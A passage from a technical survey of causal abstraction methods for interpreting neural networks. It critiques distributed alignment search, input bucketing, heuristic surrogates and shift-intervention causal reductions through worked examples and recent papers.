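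A small training set makes this worse. If a layer has more dimensions than there are training inputs, then for any labelling of those inputs, there is usually a direction that separates the classes and along which all inputs in a class have the same value. The linear condition then holds for any variable the learner constructs, if the layer has a steering direction. Testing on held-out inputs would expose variables that fit only the training set, but not spurious variables that correspond to real properties of the inputs.

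Sutter and colleagues don't advise giving up flexible maps, since networks may store some variables in ways that rotations miss, but they ask researchers to check whether an apparent pathway is parasitic. Their addition variants suggest the most direct check for a joint learner, which is to keep the learned variable, replace the rule for its effect with several absurd ones, and refit the map each time. If the absurd rules score about as well as the learned one, the score doesn't support the learned rule. Where inputs can differ in a single property, one can also train the map to match the effect of a whole-state swap, which would not reward the gender variable for changing the verb.

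## Choosing and combining candidate algorithms while fitting the mapping

A learner that can pick any variables and rules can go wrong in many ways, so some researchers limit the algorithms it can consider. Some supply a short list of candidates and use a program to choose which one applies to each input. Others start with a crude algorithm and refine it where it fails, or take the variables from a simple model of the network's behaviour. In each case, DAS or a similar method fits the mapping to the network's activations.

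### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a network may follow different algorithms on different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and wrote down seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable, $P$. In three of them, $P$ is one of the inputs, $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. In three others it is the sum of two inputs, and in the last it is the sum of all three.

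They used DAS to look for each $P$ in subspaces of up to 256 dimensions at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could locate all three single inputs. At layer 11, only the total fitted. In the layers between, all the candidates fitted partly, except the total, and $X+Y$ did better than the other partial sums. They suggest $X+Y$ did better because GPT-2 has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

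They conclude that the network is at different stages of the sum for different inputs. A combined model represents this by dividing the inputs into cells and assigning a candidate algorithm to each. For example, the network might add $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once otherwise. On any input, only the assigned candidate's variable has a value.

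1. Train a DAS subspace for each candidate on swaps between inputs of all kinds. These subspaces then stay fixed.
2. For each candidate, run the swap on every pair of inputs in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 otherwise.
3. Sort the inputs by their total score, and add them to a cell one at a time while the cell's average pair score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
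4. Keep the largest cell that any candidate achieves, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Give any leftover inputs to the model that stores only the total.

The threshold sets the faithfulness, which is the IIA within a cell. Strength is the share of inputs assigned to a candidate other than the total. Like the output copy in the three-input network, the total fits every layer perfectly but describes no intermediate steps, so Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. Excluding it from strength rules out the most obvious trivial answer, but a candidate whose $P$ is just $X$ still counts, even though it only relays an input.

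There are $7^{1000}$ ways to assign seven candidates to 1,000 inputs, so the search space is very large. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single candidates when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but there was no difference at 0.8.

The second task was evaluating Boolean expressions such as NOT ($X$ AND NOT $Y$). Each expression has two truth values, an AND or an OR, and three places for an optional NOT, which makes 64 inputs. One can evaluate the bracket first or use De Morgan's laws to move the outer NOT inside it. At layer 10, no single candidate in the groups the paper describes covered more than half of the inputs with an IIA of 100%. One pair of candidates covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

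### What a swap with no effect would score

If the learned subspace had no effect on the output, swaps would still agree with the algorithm on about 75% of pairs. Replacing $X$ should change the answer only if the two values of $X$ differ, which is true of half the pairs, and if $X$ matters for the base input, which is true of half the inputs (False AND $X$ is False either way). The answer should therefore change in only about a quarter of pairs, and a swap that does nothing is correct on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues report that every model covers all 64 inputs at a threshold of 0.8, which is only slightly above this baseline.

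An empty swap also does well at a threshold of 100%. If a cell contains only inputs where $X$ is True, swapping $X$ within it should never change anything, so the empty swap always passes. That cell contains half the inputs, and a second candidate can cover half the rest in the same way. In the table, $X'$ is $X$ after its own optional NOT, $V$ is $X'$ after the outer one, and $OP_2$ records whether $X$ has a NOT.

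| Candidates | Most inputs an empty swap can cover at 100% IIA | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 50% | 50% or less |
| $X$ and $X'$ | 75% | 75% |
| $OP_2$ and $V$ | 75% | 88% |

The learned subspaces may well have carried these variables, and empty swaps can't explain the 88%. But the other figures are no higher than a subspace that does nothing could reach by chance. The addition task is a stricter test, because an empty swap could cover at most 10% of the task's inputs with any one of the six non-trivial candidates.

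Pîslar and colleagues also used the same data for selection and evaluation. For the Boolean task, they trained each subspace on 4,096 pairs, which is as many as 64 inputs can form, and they describe no held-out inputs. They computed each cell's IIA on the same pairs that determined the cell. With a 256-dimensional subspace and only 64 inputs, memorisation is a real possibility. It is less likely for addition, where they trained on 256,000 of the million possible pairs.

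### Splitting the inputs until a wrong algorithm passes

A combined model makes no prediction when the base and source are in different cells, because the source run has no value for the base's variable. The procedure therefore tests only pairs within a cell, which make up $m/n$ of all pairs if the $n$ inputs fall into cells of $m$ inputs each.

In the three-input network, the wrong algorithm with $Z = x_1$ on $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ scored 32/64, failing whenever base and source had different values of $x_2$. We can split the inputs into two cells, one with the four inputs where $x_2 = 0$ and one with the four where $x_2 = 1$. Then $h_1$ equals $x_1$ in the first cell and $x_1 + 1$ in the second. The split removes exactly the 32 pairs on which the wrong algorithm fails, so the algorithm passes all 16 tests in each cell and covers every input with an IIA of 100%.

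Allowing each candidate only one cell doesn't solve the problem. The wrong algorithm can still cover the four inputs with $x_2 = 0$. An equally wrong algorithm, with $Z = x_2$ on $h_1$, fails only when base and source differ in $x_1$, so it can cover two of the remaining four. Together they cover 75% of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, measured on 20 of the 64 pairs. The correct variable, $x_1 + x_2$, would have covered all eight inputs by itself. When a combination of candidates does much better than each one alone, the right variable may be missing from the list.

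An even cruder way to make a candidate pass is to take any algorithm that gives the right outputs, map its variable to a part of the network that has no effect, and group the inputs into cells by the variable's value. Swaps within a cell should not change the answer, and they don't. In the three-input network, "$x_1$ equals $x_3$" would pass on the unused unit $h_3$ with only two cells. With one input per cell, IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy.

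A penalty on the number of table rows would discourage an arbitrary split of the inputs between algorithms. The algorithm that adds $X$ and $Y$ first needs 290 rows. If the choice of algorithm depends on all three numbers in no regular way, the table for the partial sum alone needs 1,000 rows, as many as a table listing the answer for every input.

Small cells also make it harder to tell algorithms apart, because IIA compares only final answers. In the Boolean task, if every input in a cell has the outer NOT, swapping $X'$ and swapping $V$ lead to the same predictions, so IIA can't distinguish an algorithm that works out the bracket first from one that uses De Morgan's laws.

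Because of this limit of IIA, Muratore and Mathis (2026) leave out the algorithm in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The researcher writes down the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, the answers are the four option labels, and the rule is that the base takes over the position of the source's answer. They train a subspace to follow this rule, with the network's own answers as targets. Their method performed on par with alignment trained on labels from a full algorithm on a standard benchmark. If a method can reach the same IIA without an algorithm, a joint learner can't use IIA alone to determine which algorithm is right.

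### Using the split to revise the algorithm

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, split the inputs into groups to find out what is wrong with an algorithm. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so their program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time. They also train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

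In their first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula ($o_1$ AND $o_2$) OR $o_3$, where each $o$ depends on whether two particular input tokens match or differ. Their starting algorithm had only one variable, the final answer. At one location in layer 7, DAS reached an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two buckets, and swaps succeeded within each bucket but mostly failed between them. $o_1$ AND $o_2$ was always False in the larger bucket and always True in the other.

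We would expect this if the location stored only $o_3$. After a swap, the network would combine the base's $o_1$ AND $o_2$ with the source's $o_3$ and give the source's answer in 26 of 32 equally likely cases (81%). In the larger bucket, $o_3$ alone determines the answer, so storing $o_3$ is as good as storing the answer. In the other bucket, the answer is always True, so even a swap that changed nothing would pass.

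So a wrong variable passed on nearly all inputs once they were split into two groups. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the algorithm lacked a variable, though it would raise a coverage score. They added $o_4$, defined as $o_1$ AND $o_2$. Using DAS, they then found $o_4$ almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7 and partially at a position in layer 5. Splitting the inputs at the layer 5 position separated them by $o_1$. After two rounds, they had recovered the whole formula, working down from the final answer.

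Li and colleagues guided the search by choosing the starting variable and by giving one of the classifiers that characterised the buckets the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, the building blocks of the formula the network had learned. The search space therefore consists of distinctions that researchers can recognise in the buckets, and Li and colleagues describe the method as a "structured program search". They also conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula ($o_1$ OR $o_3$) AND ($o_2$ OR $o_3$), but the searches they report cover $o_1$ to $o_4$ and leave out that formula's intermediate variables.

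Li and colleagues also applied the method to two pretrained models without revising the algorithm. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about one of them. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant sentence. When they swapped the entire activation at the last token in layer 15, the swap succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one. A rule based on these positions selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier selected inputs with an IIA of 98% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations down into many rarely active features.

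That gain is informative because a swap between the first and last sentences should change the answer, so a swap with no effect would fail. The gain in their third experiment, which looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city, isn't informative in this way. A version of DAS trained to leave other facts about the city unchanged had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. After the split, an English-speaking bucket and a Spanish-speaking one each reached about 98%. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the language unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on language would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures only a few coarse language clusters, but the result doesn't show that it captures even those.

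The 98% also follows largely from the method, since a group of inputs counts as a bucket only if 98% of its pairs are connected. In the language experiment, Li and colleagues trained the subspace on 80% of the data and built the buckets from the rest, so they fitted the mapping and chose the buckets on separate data. However, each bucket's IIA still comes from the same swaps used to choose it. The classifiers provide a better check because they sort inputs that weren't used to form the buckets. In the language experiment, the 90% reported for the classifier is its accuracy at predicting the bucket, not an IIA.

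*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a fidelity score as an average over a particular distribution of inputs and interventions, so changing the distribution changes the claim. Splitting the inputs into buckets after seeing the results changes that distribution. Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures during testing and reweights the results so that the score still refers to the original distribution. It also corrects for choosing among many candidates. A bucket's score could be reported similarly, by giving its IIA on new swaps and the share of all pairs it covers.

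### Taking the variables from the network's mistakes

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, chose the high-level variables before looking at any activations. They asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the quantity margin,

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2),$$

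where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units. The left quantity is larger if the margin is positive. Here, with base-10 logarithms, it is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less so when it was close to zero.

The researchers then fitted surrogates, simple linear models that predict how strongly the language model prefers the left answer. They compared 34 sets of input features. The table shows the share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference that some of these sets explained for metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

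| Features of the surrogate | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference, exact values | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of these two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic features | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The quantity margin does fairly well overall because the model usually answers correctly, and any correct algorithm would get credit for that. Close comparisons are more informative, and on those, knowing which number is larger and which unit is larger helps much more than knowing the exact margin.

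Sasaki and colleagues therefore made the number difference and the unit difference the variables of the high-level model and used DAS to look for them. Each test took the number difference from one source and the unit difference from another, and the algorithm predicted that the left quantity was larger if their sum was positive. At the last token of the second unit, the IIA was between 0.876 and 0.955 across four layers and three random seeds. Algorithms that stored each quantity on a common scale, or stored some or all of the original numbers and units separately, scored lower. The comparison with those that stored original numbers or units separately is not quite fair, since they had to combine pieces from three or four sources instead of two.

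The DAS test and the surrogates test slightly different hypotheses. The sum of the two differences equals the quantity margin, so the algorithm that DAS tested compares quantities correctly and contains no heuristic. For example, when comparing 5,000 mm with 1 m, or 50 mm with 1 m, the left side has the larger number and the smaller unit. A rule that uses only the signs must therefore give the same answer to both comparisons, whereas the tested algorithm correctly answers "left" to the first and "right" to the second. The high IIA suggests that the network represents the two differences separately, but it doesn't show that the network combines them by their signs. Running DAS with the sign rule would test that directly. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism.

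In this search, a surrogate would be trivial if it merely reproduced the correct rule or had so many features that it could imitate almost any behaviour. The full set of heuristic features explains the most overall, but the two signs do better on close comparisons. For DAS, an algorithm that copies the original numbers and units would be trivial, so Sasaki and colleagues included one as a baseline.

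Their use of data was the most careful of the three. They fitted the surrogates on 20,000 comparisons, tuned them on another 1,000 and scored them on 5,000 more. They trained DAS on 20,000 swaps and tested it on 1,000 others. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so a swap that changed nothing would score 50%. Some selection remained, since they compared all 34 feature sets on the same test comparisons and focused on one text position after seeing where DAS worked best. With 1,000 swaps, the simplest of Asiaee's 95% confidence intervals extends about 4 percentage points either way, so the similar gap between seeds at layer 20 (0.917 to 0.955) is unremarkable.

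Choosing variables from behaviour works only if the network makes mistakes. GPT-2 small adds three numbers perfectly after fine-tuning, so every correct order of addition predicts its answers equally well. A surrogate fitted to those answers couldn't distinguish between the orders, so choosing one would require intervening on the activations.

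## Learning a small linear causal model from shift interventions

When a network makes no mistakes, its behaviour gives no clue to the steps it takes, so a learner without candidate algorithms has to get its variables from interventions. Two methods from the wider field of causal modelling do this, though they were designed for simulators and general SCMs, not for neural networks. Both build each high-level variable as a weighted sum of low-level variables. One requires the researcher to specify a quantity that the small model should explain, and the other does not.

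### Adding to a value instead of replacing it

The interventions described so far replace a variable's value. A shift intervention adds a number to it and keeps the rest of the equation:

$$X_l := f_l(\mathrm{Pa}_l, U_l) + i_l$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_l$ is the set of parents of $X_l$, $U_l$ is its random noise and $i_l$ is the shift. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, use shifts because replacing many values at once hides most of their effects. Suppose $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$ is a chain in which each variable copies its parent and adds a little noise. Fixing the first three variables lets only the value of $X_3$ reach $X_4$. Shifting each of them by 1 raises $X_4$ by 3, so a single run gives information about all three. Forces in physics also act as shifts, since pushing a moving ball adds to its velocity instead of replacing it.

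Adding a vector to a layer's activations is a shift intervention. An interchange intervention also shifts the activations, by the source's values minus the base's, so the shift depends on the base input. The two methods here draw shifts at random, independently of the state they act on.

### The objective, term by term

In targeted causal reduction, the researcher picks a target $Y$, a weighted sum of low-level variables such as the final speed of an object. The method then learns causes $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ of this target. The graph is fixed in advance, with one arrow from each cause to the target and none between causes:

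$$Z_k = \tau_k^\top X, \qquad j_k = \omega_k^\top i, \qquad Y = \sum_k \alpha_k Z_k + \beta + R$$

The weights $\tau_k$ form the state map, and the weights $\omega_k$ form the intervention map, which turns the low-level shifts $i$ into a shift $j_k$ of $Z_k$. $R$ is random noise. Each low-level variable can belong to only one cause or to the target, as in constructive abstraction. Low-level shifts may not count as direct shifts of $Y$, so the small model has to explain every change in the target through its causes.

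The main term of the objective is the consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\;\|\;P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The distribution on the left comes from shifting the low-level model and then summarising the result, and the one on the right comes from shifting the small model directly. The loss therefore measures how much interventional consistency is violated on average, over the distribution of shifts the researcher chose.

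This loss is the sum of two parts. One compares the distributions of the causes. The other compares how the target depends on the causes after each shift with the small model's unshifted rule, so a single rule has to work after every shift. Kekić and colleagues prove that the loss is never smaller than the mismatch in the target alone, which means that a small loss guarantees good predictions about the target. They compute it as if all distributions were Gaussian. For a single cause, the part about the causes is

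$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{(\mu_Z + \omega^\top i - \hat\mu^{(i)})^2}{\sigma_Z^2} + \frac{\hat\sigma^{2\,(i)}}{\sigma_Z^2} - \ln\frac{\hat\sigma^{2\,(i)}}{\sigma_Z^2} - 1\right]$$

where $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are the small model's mean and variance, and the symbols with hats are those measured in the simulation after shift $i$. The first fraction grows if the shift moves the cause by a different amount than $\omega$ predicts. The remaining terms are zero only if the variances match.

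With several causes, the objective needs two more terms. The overlap loss is the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of causes, with their signs removed. It is 0 if no low-level variable has weight in both causes and 1 if the two have the same pattern of weights. The balancing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \|\alpha_k\tau_k\|^2}}{\sum_k \|\alpha_k\tau_k\|} + \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \|\alpha_k\omega_k\|^2}}{\sum_k \|\alpha_k\omega_k\|}$$

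With two causes, each fraction is 1 if one cause has all the weight and about 0.71 if both have the same amount. Without this term, all the weight could go to a single cause. The full objective is the consistency loss plus these two terms, each multiplied by a factor that the researcher sets.

### The exact solution for linear models

If the low-level model is itself linear with Gaussian noise, one can write down the answer. Let $X = AX + U + i$, where the matrix $A$ holds the strengths of the arrows. Divide the variables into the group 0 from which the target is computed and the group $\Omega$ of all the others, and assume that no arrows lead from group 0 back to $\Omega$. If the researcher shifts every variable in $\Omega$, there is exactly one single-cause reduction with a loss of zero, up to rescaling:

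$$\tau_1 = A_{0\Omega}^\top (I - A_{00})^{-\top}\tau_0, \qquad \omega_1 = (I - A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-\top}\tau_1$$

The weight of a variable in $\tau_1$ is its direct effect on the target, with the other variables in $\Omega$ held fixed. Its weight in $\omega_1$ is the total effect of shifting it, including effects through other variables. In the chain, $\tau_1 = (0, 0, 1)$ because only $X_3$ acts on $X_4$ directly, and $\omega_1 = (1, 1, 1)$ because a shift to $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$ reaches $X_4$.

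The shifts have to move $Z$ by exactly the amount that $\omega_1$ predicts, so only one intervention map is possible. In Beckers and Halpern's example, two models match although only one has an arrow, because the researcher can choose the intervention map freely.

The proof also holds if the shifts vary continuously around zero, or if they form a finite set that includes the zero shift and as many linearly independent shifts as there are variables. With a finite set, a layer with 1,000 units would need at least 1,000 linearly independent shifts. Leaving a variable unshifted can make the solution non-unique. If nobody shifts $X_3$ in the chain, both $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ reach a loss of zero, since either one transmits all the shifts to $X_4$. $X_3$ predicts the target better, but the researcher intervened on $X_2$.

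For several causes, Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution is unique up to reordering and rescaling if the number of causes is the largest that allows zero loss and effects along different paths don't cancel exactly. They checked the single-cause formula by training on random linear models, with 20 draws of the arrow strengths. The learned weights converged to the predicted ones.

### What the causes are in the three-input network

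Applying these formulas to the three-input network shows how useful the uniqueness result is. The network's hidden units were $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_3$ and $h_3 = 0$, and its output was $h_1 + h_2$. To meet the assumptions, we make the inputs Gaussian instead of binary, add a little noise to every unit, and take the output as the target.

With one cause, the unique solution is $Z = h_1 + h_2$, the output copy. The same happens in every linear model, because $\tau_1$ collects everything that determines the target except the target's own noise. A single-cause reduction therefore never finds an intermediate step. Its weights still show how much each variable matters for the target, so it works more like an attribution method than a way to discover an algorithm.

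With two causes, the solution is $Z_1 = h_1$ and $Z_2 = h_2$. Shifts to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $h_1$ count towards $Z_1$, and shifts to $x_3$ and $h_2$ count towards $Z_2$. Requiring the causes to be independent singles out the partial sum $x_1 + x_2$, which neither IIA nor a preference for low or high entropy could do. The unused unit $h_3$ could form a third cause with $\alpha_3 = 0$, so one should count only causes that affect the target.

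Small changes to the network break this result. Suppose that $h_2$ is $x_2 + x_3$ instead. Shifting $x_2$ now moves both hidden units, but $x_2$ can belong to only one group, so the small model would predict that only one cause moves. No two-cause solution is exact any more, leaving only the output copy. Adding a unit $g = h_1 + h_2$ between the original hidden layer and the output has the same result, because everything then reaches the output through $g$. In trained networks, most units depend on most inputs, so I expect the exact solution to be a single cause almost always.

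If the low-level model leaves out the inputs and treats the hidden units as independent, every unit that affects the output can be its own cause, which amounts to the full copy. If the researcher asks for fewer causes, several groupings of the units fit equally well. For example, four independent units with equal weights can form two groups in seven ways. The balancing loss narrows these to the three that put two units in each group, but it doesn't distinguish between those three.

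### Four masses on springs

Kekić and colleagues tested the method with several causes on a simulation of four masses joined by springs and floating freely in a plane. The masses were 0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5 units. The low-level variables were the horizontal and vertical velocities of all four masses at 21 time points, 168 in total. Random shifts changed every velocity at every step. The target was the speed of the centre of mass in the diagonal direction.

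Springs can't change the total momentum of the system, so the horizontal and vertical motions of the centre of mass are independent. After training on 10,000 simulations, the two learned causes matched these motions. The learned rule was $Y \approx -0.226\,Z_1 + 0.220\,Z_2$, with $Z_1$ for the vertical direction and $Z_2$ for the horizontal. The minus sign doesn't matter, because reversing the signs of both a cause and its coefficient leaves the rule unchanged. The weights in the intervention map were proportional to the masses, as physics predicts, so the same change in velocity counts almost nine times as much for the heaviest mass as for the lightest.

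The overlap and balancing terms were necessary, because without them the horizontal velocities towards the end of the simulation appeared in both causes. Training could also get stuck, so the researchers started from five random initialisations and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

The number of causes also depends on the coordinates. If the simulation's axes were turned by 45 degrees, the target would be the motion along one axis, and motion along the other would not affect it. The exact solution would then have one cause instead of two, even though the masses and target would be the same.

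### Maps that are not linear

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider et al., 2025) lets the state map and the intervention map be non-linear but keeps the effect of the single cause on the target linear. It adds a penalty that keeps the distribution of the cause close to Gaussian. The loss compares only means and variances, so without the penalty a flexible map could produce a cause with a far from Gaussian distribution and still score well.

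Their uniqueness theorem assumes that the noise is additive, that the noise in the causes is independent of the noise in the target, that the noise distribution meets a mild mathematical condition, and that the cause has some effect. Under these assumptions, a reduction that is exact for every possible shift is unique, apart from rescaling and adding a constant. This is because the average target must equal $\alpha$ times the average of $Z$ plus $\beta$ after every shift. Under the condition on the noise, two functions whose averages agree after every shift must be the same function, so $\alpha Z + \beta$ must equal the expected value of the target given the low-level causes. The unique reduction therefore again copies the predictable part of the target.

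An exact solution doesn't always exist. Kekić and colleagues prove that one exists for a narrow family of models, in which the target depends on each low-level cause only through the part of that cause that its own parents don't explain. On ten random models from this family, training with neural networks as the two maps found the known solution.

They then explained trained control policies, using the states and actions of whole episodes as the low-level variables and the total reward as the target. The shifts were small random changes to the policy's actions. One policy had learned to swing a pendulum upright, a task that is symmetric between left and right. The learned cause separated episodes that began at the bottom right and swung clockwise from those that began at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise, and the clockwise episodes earned more reward. Average rewards from the two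 starting areas confirmed this bias. For a second policy, the intervention map indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would increase the reward, and this policy did let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction.

These findings about behaviour are useful, but they come from the weights of a single cause, and nobody examined the activations of the neural networks used as policies.

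### Two layers without a target

Without a target, even a very small linear model has infinitely many consistent abstractions. Take a first layer with units $u_1$ and $u_2$ and a second layer with units

$$v_1 = 2u_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad v_2 = u_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$ and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. We want one high-level variable for each layer, $Z$ for the first and $W$ for the second, with an arrow from $Z$ to $W$. For any weights $a$ and $b$, let

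$$W = a v_1 + b v_2, \qquad Z = 2a\,u_1 + b\,u_2.$$

Then $W$ is always $Z$ plus noise, and shifting $u_1$ or $u_2$ changes $Z$ and $W$ by the same amount. Every choice of $a$ and $b$ gives a perfectly consistent model, including $a = b = 0$, which makes both variables constant.

Specifying a target removes this freedom. If the target is $v_1 + v_2$, then $a = b = 1$ and the cause must be $2u_1 + u_2$. The more obvious choice, $u_1 + u_2$, fails for the same reason as total cholesterol. Shifting either $u_1$ or $u_2$ by 1 raises the sum by 1, but the target rises by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. The best small model with this wrong cause has a consistency loss of 0.51 when the shifts have a standard deviation of 3 but only 0.09 when it is 1, so small shifts barely penalise a wrong variable.

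The target also determines what the explanation can contain. With $v_1$ as the target, the cause is $u_1$, and the explanation omits $u_2$ and $v_2$, although the network still computes with them.

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, study the case where the high-level model is completely unknown. Several consistent abstractions typically exist in this case, so they add a projection loss to the Kullback-Leibler consistency loss. The projection loss selects the abstraction that best captures the variation in the low-level variables, which eliminates trivial solutions. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.

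Using ordinary PCA in place of this loss shows what such a criterion does in the example. The four units have a total variance of 9, with 5 from $v_1$, 2 from $v_2$ and 2 from the first layer. The table shows how much of this variance some consistent abstractions capture when all weight vectors are scaled to length 1.

| $W$ | $Z$ | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $u_1$ | 67% |
| $v_1 + v_2$ | $2u_1 + u_2$ | 50% |
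| $v_1 - v_2$ | $2u_1 - u_2$ | 50% |
| $v_2$ | $u_2$ | 33% |
| Constant | Constant | 0% |

The criterion rejects the constant and selects the path from $u_1$ to $v_1$. If the coefficient from $u_2$ to $v_2$ were 3 instead of 1, the variance of $v_2$ would be 10 and the criterion would select the other path. Zhu and colleagues' experiments similarly show how the abstraction that their loss selects depends on the causal coefficients.

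Ordinary PCA would also switch to the path from $u_2$ to $v_2$ if the noise in $v_2$ had a variance of 5, even though the effect of $u_2$ on $v_2$ would be unchanged. A criterion for causal models should distinguish these two cases. Zhu and colleagues show that their projection loss has a causal interpretation, which should help readers judge when capturing variation is the right aim. The theorem for a known target is a different kind of result, a guarantee that only one answer exists.

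In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) describe the underlying choice as a trade-off between consistency and information loss. In the example, the constant is perfectly consistent and loses all the information. They propose four measures for different tasks and find that the choice of measure can change the resulting abstraction. So the extra term encodes what the researcher wants to keep, as well as breaking ties.

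Most other methods avoid the problem by starting with more information. The algorithms in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) are given both causal models, the relevant low-level variables and the high-level variable each belongs to, and learn only how values translate between the two levels. *Causal Abstraction Learning Based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* needs neither the SCMs nor interventional data, but it does need the distribution of the high-level variables, which it assumes to lie on a subspace of the low-level distribution. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) builds abstractions by clustering the low-level variables and their values. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) comes closest to solving the joint problem. Its algorithm learns the high-level model,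 the low-level model and the map between them from observational data, provided that the noise is not Gaussian. The main benefit is that the small model speeds up the recovery of the large one, which doesn't help with a network whose weights are already known. The paper calls learning an abstraction without knowing the high-level model an open problem.

### Applying the methods to activations

Some of this carries over to networks easily. The target can be the difference between the network's scores for two answers, and a researcher can shift any activation exactly and as often as needed. Independent shifts also help protect against parasite features. In the example of gender and verb number, the learned coordinate mixed the inactive neuron $g$ with the direction $n$ that controls the verb. Shifting $g$ alone moves the mixed coordinate but not the verb's score, so any weight on $g$ increases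 the consistency loss. Swaps don't reveal this problem because they move $g$ and $n$ together. However, shifting single units can create activations that the network never produces by itself.

**Noise.** The theorems assume that every low-level variable has its own noise, but a network's input completely determines its activations. If the output is an exact function of the causes, the variance of the target given the causes is zero, and the Gaussian formula divides by zero. Adding artificial noise to the units avoids this, but the results then depend on the amount of noise, and with enough of it the loss for a wrong variable is close to zero. In the two-layer example with shifts of standard deviation 1, the loss for the wrong cause $u_1 + u_2$ is 0.35 if the target has almost no noise of its own, 0.09 if that noise has a variance of 2, and 0.005 if it has a variance of 50.

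**Linearity.** A linear reduction can also fail to find any cause. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which is XOR when both inputs are bits, and each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raising $x_1$ raises the target when $x_2 = 0$ and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2 = 1$. These effects cancel on average, so the best linear cause has a coefficient of zero, and the whole computation ends up in the small model's noise term.

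A linear reduction works better when a non-linear system's behavior branches only once. Kekić and colleagues simulated a ball that rolls into one of two valleys separated by a hump. The learned rule, $Y \approx 1.37\,Z + 0.45$, separated runs in which the ball had enough momentum to cross the hump from those in which it didn't. The weights were concentrated on the moment of crossing, although the ball's position just before the end would have predicted the outcome better.

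The non-linear version doesn't fully solve the XOR problem. To keep its maps readable, Kekić and colleagues make $Z$ a sum of functions that each depend on one variable at one time step. No such sum can compute XOR or whether two objects match, so the method couldn't represent either step of hierarchical equality from the objects themselves. A map that is a general neural network could represent both steps, but it would be harder to interpret.

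**Disjoint groups.** Separate groups of neurons rarely match the quantities that a network computes, which is why DAS rotates the activations first. But the uniqueness theorem for several causes holds only for fixed coordinates, as the turned axes in the simulation with springs illustrate. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions, with independent noise, and the target is a weighted sum of them. One rotation turns the target into a single coordinate, and others spread it over two, ten or a hundred independent coordinates. All of these solutions are exact, so a joint learner that also chose the rotation would need another criterion to select one. It would still have to assign each coordinate to a single cause. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) uses a low-rank causal graph to learn a high-level model, and such a graph lets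 the groups overlap.

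## Learning latent factors with a low-rank causal graph

The method of Saulus and colleagues learns a few latent factors through which the low-level variables influence one another. It learns them from recordings of those variables, some made under interventions. It needs neither a candidate algorithm nor a target, and it lets groups of units overlap. The factors, which are not recorded directly, become the variables of the high-level model, and the arrows between them become its graph.

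### Factor graphs and Boolean factorisation

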